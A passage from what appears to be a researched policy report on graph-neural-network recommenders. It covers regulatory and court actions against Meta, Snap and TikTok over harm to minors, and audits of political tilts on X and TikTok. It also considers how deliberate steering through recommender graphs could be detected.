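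A GNN could behave in this way, though. If an adult follows ten pupils at one school, a system that only counts shared connections will suggest those pupils' friends. A GNN can reach further, because after three rounds of message passing the adult's embedding also includes information about pupils who share no connections with the adult. If engineers train the model on accepted suggestions, as VK does, every child who accepts a stranger's request adds another positive example to the training data.

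According to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, the court ordered Meta not to recommend any under-18 account in the state to an adult who has no connection to it. This does not require a change to the recommendation model, because Meta could comply by filtering the finished list of suggestions. The filter works only if Meta knows who is under 18, so the order also requires Meta to treat users as minors by default when it cannot estimate their age precisely. The judge left WhatsApp out of the order because it does not recommend content or people.

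### Snapchat's Quick Add

Quick Add, Snapchat's friend-suggestion feature, has a partial link to GNNs, because Snapchat's engineers report using GNN embeddings to find candidates for friend suggestions.

New Mexico sued Snap, which owns Snapchat, in September 2024. Investigators had set up a decoy account posing as a 14-year-old girl, and the state alleged that Snapchat then suggested accounts of adults looking for sexual material. Snap replied that the investigators had used the decoy to send friend requests to suspicious accounts, and that the suggestions followed from those requests.

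If Snap is right, the investigation showed that the feature responds to the connections a user makes, as one would expect from message passing, but not that Snapchat introduces an ordinary 14-year-old to such people. However, a child who accepts a single request from an offender has also made a connection, and may then see something similar to what the decoy saw.

Since January 2022 Snap has suggested a minor to another user only if the two have a certain number of friends in common. This excludes complete strangers but gives less protection against someone who has already persuaded several pupils at a school to accept a friend request, since that person now shares friends with the rest.

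Other states, including Florida and Utah, have sued Snap over child safety more generally. In the Meta case, the New Mexico court recorded, based on testimony by the state's own representative, that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion. In this crime, an offender typically threatens to publish a victim's intimate images. The court's statement is not a finding against Quick Add, because it describes where the crime takes place, not how offenders and victims met.

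### What the Digital Services Act requires

The most detailed official evidence on feeds comes from the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the two articles the Commission relies on. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the serious risks their services create for society, including how recommender design contributes to them. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

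A company can therefore break the law by failing to examine a risk properly, even if nobody proves that its feed made a particular person ill. This makes the law easier to enforce, but it also makes a breach weaker evidence of harm than it may sound.

The Commission published three preliminary findings about feeds in 2026.

| Date | Service | Main concern | Examples of changes sought |
|---|---|---|---|
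| 6 February | TikTok | "Addictive design": infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective screen-time breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | The same four features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks; make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
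| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Rely more on users' explicit preferences; stop using viewing time to recommend videos; make controls easier to use; test the algorithm regularly |

The February case rests partly on omissions from TikTok's own risk assessment. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission says the company disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also argues that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents.

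The July case against Meta makes nearly the same points. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that Meta disregarded information about how tuning its short videos and stories could lead to excessive use. A separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open.

The experiments on compulsive use partly support the complaint about tools. When researchers guided people through setting daily limits, use fell by 16 per cent, so a well-designed tool can work. There is less evidence for the claim that these features put the brain into "autopilot mode", and neither announcement separates the recommender's effect from that of infinite scroll or notifications. Some lawyers also doubt the July case. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes its legal basis as "contestable"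 and argues that the announcement makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic act.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

The November finding is the only one of the three that directly targets a recommender. In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, officials describe a feedback loop in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. They consider this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

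Such a loop could build up even if the user's tastes never changed. Suppose 10 of the first 100 videos are about weight loss, and the user watches 80 per cent of those to the end but only 40 per cent of the others. Then 8 of the 44 videos they finish, or 18 per cent, are about weight loss. If 18 per cent of the next 100 videos are about weight loss, and each later batch is also matched to what the user finished in the one before, the share rises to 31, 47 and then 64 per cent. A real feed mixes in other material, so it would probably narrow more slowly, and a firm limit on repetition would stop the process.

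TikTok says in its 2025 risk assessment that it uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a run of similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. Isola points out that the company does not disclose how much repetition it allows. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so the number of removals does not show whether it works.

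Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that Commission officials obtained internal documents and examined about 20,000 videos with help from specialists in mental health and system design. The officials deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day". They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

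Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the button fails because the algorithm puts viewing time above a user's choice to see less of something. TikTok's live test of a GNN shows one way this can happen. When a user watches a video for a long time but gives it negative feedback, the training label is 0, the same as for a video the user ignored, so an explicit objection never counts for more than indifference. There is no evidence that the For You feed uses this formula, so it is still unknown whether the button's failure is linked to GNNs.

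Officials told journalists that they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable for their purpose, because testing a feed from outside can reveal repetition whatever model produces it. But they have kept their methods secret to stop platforms preparing for the tests, so other researchers can't check the results.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Its spokesperson said users have direct and intuitive control over what they see.

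An internal TikTok review that Bloomberg obtained may be more revealing than either side's statements. According to Martin, TikTok had developed design changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. That group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide, though this does not establish that the feed caused his death. TikTok could have measured the harm done by repetition by comparing the control group with other users. Such results, if the company collected them, would be stronger evidence than an analysis of videos.

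TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which TikTok does not publish. Meta faces the same maximum percentage. Its advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and a full year of sales at that rate would put its maximum fine at about $14 billion.

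No such fine had followed by early November. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the rabbit-hole finding as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and notes that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences. The part of the proceedings on advertising transparency ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok, so a preliminary finding can lead to changes without a fine.

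### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts have gone further, with two reaching verdicts. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley claimed that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Fortune, 2026). On 25 March 2026, it found that each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, that this negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, and that each company had failed to warn of the dangers. Good Morning America reported a vote of ten to two on every question. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, which allowed it to award punitive damages.

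Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) divides the $6 million total into $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The jury assigned 70 per cent of the compensation to Meta, which brings Meta's share of the total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million.

Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", while Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) also quotes a juror who said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it." In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according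 to KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

A substantial factor need not be the only cause of an injury, or even the main one. The jury was judging one woman's history and the design of whole platforms, so its verdict doesn't show how many other people have suffered in the same way, or how much of her injury came from recommendations rather than notifications, "like" counts or messages from friends. The link between her injury and GNNs is also unknown.

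### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico's case against Meta had two parts. In the first, a jury found on 24 March 2026 that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times by misrepresenting or omitting the risks of its platforms. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million.

The judge had told jurors to work out how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. The resulting figure of 75,000 could include teenagers who came to no harm, so it is not a count of injured children. WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reports that one juror chose the maximum penalty because, in the juror's view, each child was worth it.

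In the second part, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard evidence in May without a jury and decided in August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning that they interfered with rights shared by the whole community. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. The penalty and the fund together come to $942 million, or about a day and a half of Meta's advertising revenue. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* compares Meta's position to that of lead paint manufacturers and calls the legal theory the first of its kind. Meta said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*.

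The judgment is especially useful for what it quotes from Meta's records on engagement:

- A presentation from May 2020 described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens". A diagram in it ran from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent.
- A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. It also found that 7.4 per cent used the app at times that probably cut into their sleep.
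- Research from June 2023 noted that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".
- Data on New Mexico's teenagers showed that the top 1 per cent by time spent were on Facebook for at least 290 minutes a day.

Witnesses also described an internal 2018 report that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". These records are good evidence of what Meta knew, but weaker evidence of how many teenagers were ill, because behaviour associated with problematic use is not a diagnosis.

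Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified as an expert on algorithms, explained that developers set the goals of a ranking system and could choose others. For example, Meta could ask users more often what they value. It could also measure the value of a feed over a long period, whereas Narayanan found that it commonly used very short experiments. Most published tests of GNNs were also short.

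To estimate the harm, the court relied on Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, who analysed a 2023 survey of the state's young people. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one concern, the proportion was 21 per cent. These figures imply that nearly half of the age group had a concern of some kind, so the definition of a concern must be broad.

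Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey. A survey estimate is still less reliable than one from an experiment, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more, and the adjustments may not fully remove that effect. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the judge found the expert's own presentation of the data incomplete. The estimate also covers all social media, and most users are on several platforms. The judge accounted for this by reducing Meta's payment to reflect its market share.

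The judge agreed with the state that Meta had designed its features to maximise engagement and that they harmed teenagers, but he refused every request to change how the recommendation algorithms rank posts. PPC Land quotes him calling the proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also thought such orders would probably violate the right to free speech and Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

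He took the same view of infinite scroll and autoplay. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his reasoning that features found across the industry are a matter for legislatures and government agencies. Removing them from Meta's apps alone could have driven users away without protecting the teenagers who moved to a rival.

The judge ordered Meta to make changes that are easy to measure. It must limit under-18s in New Mexico to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, hide "like" counts from them by default, and send them no push notifications at night or during school hours, except for urgent alerts and messages from people they know. The measures last for five years, but the five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

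These rules could provide indirect evidence about GNNs. LinkedIn's engineers found that choosing notifications with a GNN slightly increased the number of sessions. If sessions among New Mexico's teenagers fell sharply when the notifications stopped, that would suggest that whether a platform sends a notification matters far more than which model selects it.

### How selective the record is

This evidence is strong mainly because it draws on company records. Outside researchers could not have learned how many of the accounts suggested to groomers belonged to teenagers. Employees wrote most of these documents to inform colleagues, well before the trials, so they had little reason to exaggerate the harm their employer caused.

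But lawyers choose which documents a court sees. Daily Citizen's *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case* reports that Meta complained in its opening arguments that the state had "cherry-picked" its evidence. A large company produces many presentations, and a plaintiff will naturally quote the most alarming. The objection has limits, because Meta could submit its own documents. The 2022 presentation on late-night use, with its figure of 18.3 per cent, was one of Meta's exhibits.

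Selection bias is a bigger problem when comparing platforms. Far more damaging material is public about Meta than about Pinterest, LinkedIn or VK, although their use of GNNs is much better documented. The difference may be because Meta's products do more harm, or because Meta is larger and prosecutors have pursued it harder. If a company has never been taken to trial, a lack of damaging documents is not evidence that its recommender is safe.

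Some court rulings also allow a case to proceed without deciding whether the defendant caused harm. On 29 June 2026, the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) from a federal court in California rejected Meta's attempt to end a case brought by a group of states, but did not decide whether the states were right. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not protect Meta from claims about the design of its products. That ruling allows courts to hear such claims but does not decide whether they are true.

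### Laws on feeds

California and New York had already acted when the New Mexico judge left the question to legislatures. In 2024 both states adopted laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws define such a feed as one that uses data about the user to select or order what other people have posted. This definition covers a GNN as readily as any other model. It is less clear that it covers friend suggestions, where GNNs are most clearly in use.

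American courts have not settled how far the right to free speech protects ranking. On 5 August 2026, one day before the New Mexico judgment, a federal judge ruling on a California law found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech. The two decisions suggest different answers, but they do not strictly conflict, because the California ruling concerned a law and the New Mexico judgment concerned a judge's power to redesign a product.

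The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. It would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children, and officials told Martin that their investigation of TikTok had directly inspired this rule. Because the rule prohibits only sole reliance on engagement, a platform might comply by adding a minor signal, such as the topics a child picked when signing up, and leaving the system otherwise unchanged.

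Other countries have restricted access to platforms instead of regulating their design. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, and France approved a ban for under-15s in July 2026. These laws address every cause of harm at once, including other users, but they don't protect adults.

An Australian proposal would give users a right to opt out of algorithmic feeds. The Digital Services Act already contains a similar right, since Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The field experiments suggest that an opt-out would reduce the time people spend on a platform but may not undo the algorithm's earlier effects. People on X who switched to a chronological feed kept following the accounts they had found through recommendations.

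GNNs raise a further difficulty for rules about particular signals, such as the Commission's request that TikTok stop using viewing time. Engineers can stop training a model to predict viewing time and still use viewing time to decide which nodes to connect. LinkedIn's notification system predicts clicks and also uses them to connect nodes. If TikTok connected videos by viewing time and changed only what its model predicts, two weight-loss videos that the same people had watched to the end would still be neighbours, and message passing would still make their embeddings similar. A regulator checking that a company had stopped using a signal would have to inspect both how the company builds its graph and what it trains its model to predict.

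## Deliberate political steering by platform owners and states

The harms that courts and regulators have examined were mostly side effects of optimising for engagement. A platform's owner, or a government with power over the owner, could also deliberately change a recommender to favour a party or a point of view. China has rules that require something close to this. Elsewhere, the evidence is mainly one well-sourced report about Twitter and a series of audits that found partisan tilts but could not establish their cause.

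### Telling the causes of a tilt apart

A feed may favour one political side because its recommender has learned that posts from that side get more engagement. It may also do so because whoever controls the system chose to favour that side, or because outsiders exploited the system, for instance by using fake accounts to like and share a candidate's videos. A user would see much the same feed in each case, so identifying the cause takes other evidence.

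| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of engagement | The tilt matches what the model predicts people will watch or like, and changes when their behaviour changes | The tilt remains after researchers account for every signal the model uses |
| Choice by an owner or state | A setting that singles out accounts, parties or views; instructions to staff; a sudden break with no change in users' behaviour | The same tilt existed before the alleged choice |
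| Manipulation by outsiders | Accounts that act in concert; secret payments to influencers; fake likes | The tilt persists after the company removes the fake activity |

Engagement optimisation and deliberate steering can overlap. An owner who learns that engagement ranking favours one party, and keeps it for that reason, has made a political choice without changing any code. Only documents or testimony could prove the owner's motive.

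Outside researchers often use test accounts run by software, known as "sock puppets". *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) explains that these accounts are useful because they imitate a user's experience while letting researchers control the relevant variables. They can show that a tilt exists, but seldom who or what caused it.

### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

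China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that fits the Communist Party's line. Article 11 specifies where to display content that conforms to mainstream values: front pages, trending search terms, topic lists and pop-up windows. It also requires a way for staff to intervene manually.

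Article 14 forbids companies from using algorithms to manipulate rankings, control trending topics or influence public opinion. Together, these articles stop companies from steering public opinion for their own purposes and require them to steer it for the state's.

Chinese rules from before 2022 already called for recommenders that promote "mainstream values" and for manual intervention, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*. The article presents the rules as a change of strategy by a government that had relied on closing sites and punishing their operators.

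Less is known about compliance. Any company whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm within 10 working days of launch, stating the algorithm's type and submitting a self-assessment. In August 2022 the regulator published short descriptions of the first 30 registered algorithms, including that of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. These show that large companies registered, but not how much extra exposure official content receives. Government inspectors can demand technical help and data, but they must keep companies' trade secrets confidential, so outsiders learn little from the inspections.

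The penalties are also uneven. A company that breaks Article 14 and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to about $14,000. The rules set no fine of their own for failing to promote mainstream values and refer to other laws instead. These fines are small for a large platform, so any pressure to comply probably comes from the government's wider powers over the company.

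The rules cover personalised recommendation, ranking and filtering, whatever model a company uses. A company that uses a GNN could comply without changing the model, by reserving the top places in a feed for approved posts.

### The boost to Elon Musk's posts

The most detailed account of an owner altering a recommender in his own favour is Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents. On the day of the February 2023 Super Bowl, President Joe Biden's tweet about the game received nearly 29 million views, while Musk's received about 9.1 million. Musk flew back to San Francisco that night. Roughly 80 people worked on the problem after his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix it.

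Platformer reports that by the following afternoon, Twitter's code multiplied the score of Musk's tweets by 1,000. It also exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Employees called the setting a "power user multiplier", though it applied only to Musk. A boosted tweet outranks any other tweet whose score is less than 1,000 times its original score, so the prediction of what each user would like hardly matters. The engineers later lowered the multiplier but left a boost in place.

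Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* that Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. Musk said a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets, and that a review of six months of likes and views proved his tweets had not been "boosted above normal levels". The reporters stood by their story.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Some engineers believed that a fault was making Twitter show Musk's tweets only about half as often as it should, so a boost could have returned them to a normal level. That would fit the wording of Musk's denial, but Twitter would still have written a special rule for its owner.

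If the report is accurate, the owner clearly chose to tilt the ranking. The aim seems to have been popularity rather than a party's success, but the same setting would work for a political campaign. The engineers altered the scores after the model had predicted engagement, so they didn't need to change the model itself. They could have altered the output of a GNN in the same way.

### X and the 2024 election

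By 2024 Musk was openly supporting Donald Trump and had given more than $100 million to a group promoting him. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared public engagement figures from January to October for Musk's account and other prominent political accounts, including those of Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson. Engagement with Musk's posts jumped in July.

| Measure | Rise for Musk | Rise for comparison accounts |
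|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

Views of Musk's posts ended up about 52 per cent higher than if they had grown at the same rate as the other accounts', while retweets were 34 per cent higher and likes 24 per cent higher by the same measure. An algorithm has more direct control over views than over likes, so the pattern is consistent with a boost. Conservative accounts also gained more visibility than progressive ones after July.

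However, the timing has another explanation. heise online's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* dates the break to 13 July, when a gunman tried to kill Trump and Musk endorsed him. Musk became a central figure in the campaign that day, which would have given millions of people a new reason to look at his posts. A sudden break is good evidence of a change in the code only if users' behaviour stayed the same, and here it almost certainly did not.

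X did not reply to a request for comment on the study. Graham and Andrejevic would be surprised if Musk were not favouring Trump, but acknowledge that nobody can be certain without access to X's systems. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* calls the findings preliminary.

Test accounts avoid part of this problem, because the researchers decide whom each one follows. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 of them on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million tweets. Thirty accounts followed Democratic politicians and left-leaning media, 30 followed Republican politicians and right-leaning media, 30 followed a balanced mix, and 30 followed nobody. None of the 120 accounts liked, clicked on or replied to anything.

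The accounts that followed nobody resembled new users. Among the 20 authors X showed them most, right-leaning authors received 30 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13 per cent. The other authors had no clear affiliation. Among the top 100, the figures were 31 and 21 per cent. Ye and colleagues gave more weight to tweets near the top of a feed because people are more likely to see them.

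For the partisan accounts, the researchers calculated how much X amplified each author $u$ compared with the balanced accounts:

$$a_u = \left(\frac{E_u^{\text{partisan}} + 1}{E_u^{\text{balanced}} + 1} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

Here $E_u$ is the author's weighted number of appearances per 1,000 tweets. An author with an $E_u$ of 3 in left-leaning feeds and 1 in balanced feeds has an amplification of 4/2 − 1, or 100 per cent. X amplified like-minded authors by an average of 37 per cent for the left-leaning accounts and 30 per cent for the right-leaning ones. The balanced accounts got a roughly even mix.

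So the rightward tilt appeared when X had almost no information about a user, and personalisation largely replaced it once an account followed a few politicians. Musk was among those whose posts X showed much less often to left-leaning accounts than to balanced ones. This seems inconsistent with a rule like the one reported in 2023, which put his posts above everyone else's, though he could still have received a smaller boost.

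A default tilt need not be deliberate. It would also arise if the most popular political accounts on X were right-leaning by then, or if more right-leaning accounts paid for subscriptions, since X reportedly prioritises paying accounts. Ye and colleagues also mention trending topics and the random interests that each account had to select at sign-up. Their paper includes no response from X.

Twitter already tilted to the right before Musk bought it. Its own researchers reported an advantage for the mainstream right in 2021, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* cites a 2025 audit of Twitter that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. Musk's politics can't explain a pattern that existed before he bought the company, though he may have strengthened it. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which X's algorithm moved some users' opinions in a conservative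 direction, does not show whether anyone intended that effect.

French prosecutors may find out more, since they can compel people to hand over evidence. The Paris prosecutor opened a preliminary inquiry in January 2025 after complaints that included possible bias in X's algorithm, and investigators searched the company's Paris offices in February 2026, according to Public Sénat's *Zones grises de l'information* (2026). Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the case passed to investigating judges in May, after Musk failed to appear for questioning. In June, Laurent Buanec, X's director for France, defended the platform to French senators as a champion of free expression. The investigation also covers matters such as sexual deepfakes made with Grok, and opening it does not establish that the allegations are true.

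### TikTok and the 2024 election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the largest audit of political recommendations on TikTok. The researchers created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks and set their locations to New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, though a few in Georgia skipped this step. All of them then spent six days watching whatever the For You feed recommended. The 323 usable runs, out of 567, produced about 284,000 recommendations.

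Three language models classified the videos that had English transcripts, about a quarter of the total. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. Most of that gap came from videos criticising the account's own party, which made up 14.2 per cent of the partisan content shown to Democratic accounts and 5.8 per cent of that shown to Republican accounts.

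Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether engagement could explain the tilt. They scored each feed by subtracting the Democratic share of its political videos from the Republican share, so a feed with 60 per cent Republican and 40 per cent Democratic videos would score 0.2. They simulated 48 simple recommenders that picked videos in proportion to publicly visible counts such as likes, comments or followers. The earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), reported a real skew of about 0.2 towards Republicans, whereas most of the simulated recommenders leaned towards Democrats.

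That makes an explanation based on likes unlikely, but the public data omit how long people watch, which may be TikTok's most important signal. According to a calculation in the 2025 version, a hidden measure of engagement would have to differ between the parties' videos by 98 times as much as likes did to explain the skew. But if the two sides' videos got nearly equal numbers of likes, a gap 98 times as large could still be an ordinary difference in viewing time.

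Another rival explanation is the supply of partisan content. Of the 12 Democratic channels used to train the accounts, eight belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may therefore have matched the two groups of accounts with viewers who differed in more than party. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* acknowledges that the supply was uneven and that the experiment inherited some of the imbalance.

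The researchers have been firmer in public than in the final paper. In PsyPost's *TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds*, Talal Rahwan, one of the senior researchers, said the algorithm "was not neutral". The *Nature* paper states that the data cannot show whether TikTok's rules, the supply of content or something else caused the tilt. The same group had reported a left-leaning tilt on YouTube in 2023, so its methods do not always produce a Republican result.

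Neither version of the paper includes a response from TikTok. The company stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November, which ended the data collection. This may have been routine security, but it stopped the researchers from checking whether the skew continued after the election.

Many American politicians suspected deliberate steering because TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is Chinese. There is some precedent in a 2019 Guardian report, cited in the 2025 version of the paper, on internal guidelines that suggested TikTok was censoring subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. Those guidelines concerned moderation and are not evidence that anyone adjusted the recommender in 2024. The skew was also fairly stable over the 27 weeks, with no sudden break that might suggest a change in the code.

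### The annulled election in Romania

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, after newly declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok.

The evidence points mainly to manipulation by outsiders. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers had identified thousands of bot-like accounts working together to promote Georgescu. If a recommender treats likes, comments and shares as signs of interest, fake ones can cause it to show a video to real people without any help from the platform, and those people may then respond to the video themselves.

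The intelligence documents also alleged that TikTok had favoured Georgescu by failing to label his videos as election content. TikTok denied treating him differently from other candidates. The European Commission opened proceedings that December into whether the company had done enough to prevent such manipulation, including manipulation of its recommender, but not into whether it had deliberately favoured him.

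The public evidence did not show how many of Georgescu's video views came from recommendations triggered by fake activity, or how many votes those views changed. Not all the promotion was foreign or fake. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that an influencer campaign paid for by the National Liberal Party, then in government, had ended up benefiting him. Many voters also wanted a candidate like him. When Romania reran the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, his ally George Simion won about 41 per cent in the first round but lost the run-off.

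### VK's ownership

VK has closer ties to a government than any other company known to recommend friends with a GNN. Its founder, Pavel Durov, left in 2014 and said he had refused to share data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups with Russia's security service. In December 2021 the insurer Sogaz and Gazprom-Media, both linked to the state gas company Gazprom, took control of VK. Vladimir Kiriyenko became chief executive that month. His father, Sergei, is a senior official in President Vladimir Putin's administration.

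State influence on what Russians can see on VK is well documented. In 2023 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared VK's search results in Russia, Ukraine and Canada. It found that in Russia, VK blocked material about Ukraine, Belarus, protests and LGBT people, as well as posts by independent news organisations. VK blocked this content under legal orders, and anyone can detect such blocking by searching from two countries.

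None of this is evidence about friend suggestions, and VK's published tests did not measure their political effects. A government that wanted to influence opinion on VK would have quicker tools, such as blocking a page or promoting a news item. Ownership gives the Russian state the opportunity, and perhaps a motive, to misuse the friend recommender, but nobody has published evidence that it has done so.

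An audit could look for such evidence. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes an audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature. Some test accounts built their networks with the recommender's suggestions and others without them. On VK, researchers could create accounts that differ only in the political groups they join, then compare the friends VK suggests. However, VK friendships need the other person's consent, so a test account could not build a realistic network without involving real people.

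### Whether outsiders could detect steering with a GNN

There is no publicly documented case of anyone using a GNN to shift opinion on purpose. The closest candidate is China, where companies such as Alibaba have published GNN recommenders and all recommender providers must promote official values. A GNN there may already help to do so, but there is no public evidence of this.

The absence of a known case is only weak reassurance, because some forms of steering would be very hard to detect. Test accounts are best at detecting a crude boost, which makes the same authors appear in unrelated feeds. A change to the graph would be subtler. If engineers gave extra weight to the edges that lead to one party's accounts, message passing would spread the effect through the embeddings of neighbouring nodes, and each user would see slightly more of the favoured accounts closest to them. The effect would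 vary between users and look like ordinary homophily.

Detecting small tilts also requires large samples. Researchers would need about 25,500 independent recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in one party's share of recommendations from 20 to 21 per cent. Ye and colleagues collected far more tweets than that, but thousands of tweets shown to one account are not independent, so the number of accounts matters more. Researchers would also need to know what the share would have been without the steering.

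Targeted changes would be even harder to detect. The programs that choose whom to influence pick a few well-placed people, such as 50 in a network of 5,000. If a platform altered only those people's feeds, a random sample of 120 real users would have about a 30 per cent chance of including none of them. Newly created test accounts would not reveal the changes, because they have too few connections to be worth targeting.

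Published code reveals less about what users will see than Musk suggested in March 2023, about six weeks after the reported boost. *A Code-Level Audit of X* quotes his promise that any interested person would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". A company can remove a multiplier before it publishes the code, and the code for a GNN does not include the graph or its edge weights. Training data can also introduce bias. The audit lists a post in which Musk invited users to supply "divisive facts" for training Grok, the language model he planned to adapt for X's recommendations. A ranking model trained on such material might favour one side even if its code never mentioned a party.

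An investigator with access to the company's systems could settle much of this. With the graph, the trained model and a record of past changes, the investigator could compute the same users' recommendations with and without a suspicious set of edges and compare the results. Internal messages could then show why someone had added those edges.

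## What researchers have said and done about later use

Researchers at universities and companies have published GNN methods for years, often with working code, so a company or government that wanted to steer opinion with a GNN would not need to invent one. Some of these researchers have also written about how others might misuse their work, partly because of a rule that a large conference introduced in 2020.

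### The impact statement and the checklist that replaced it

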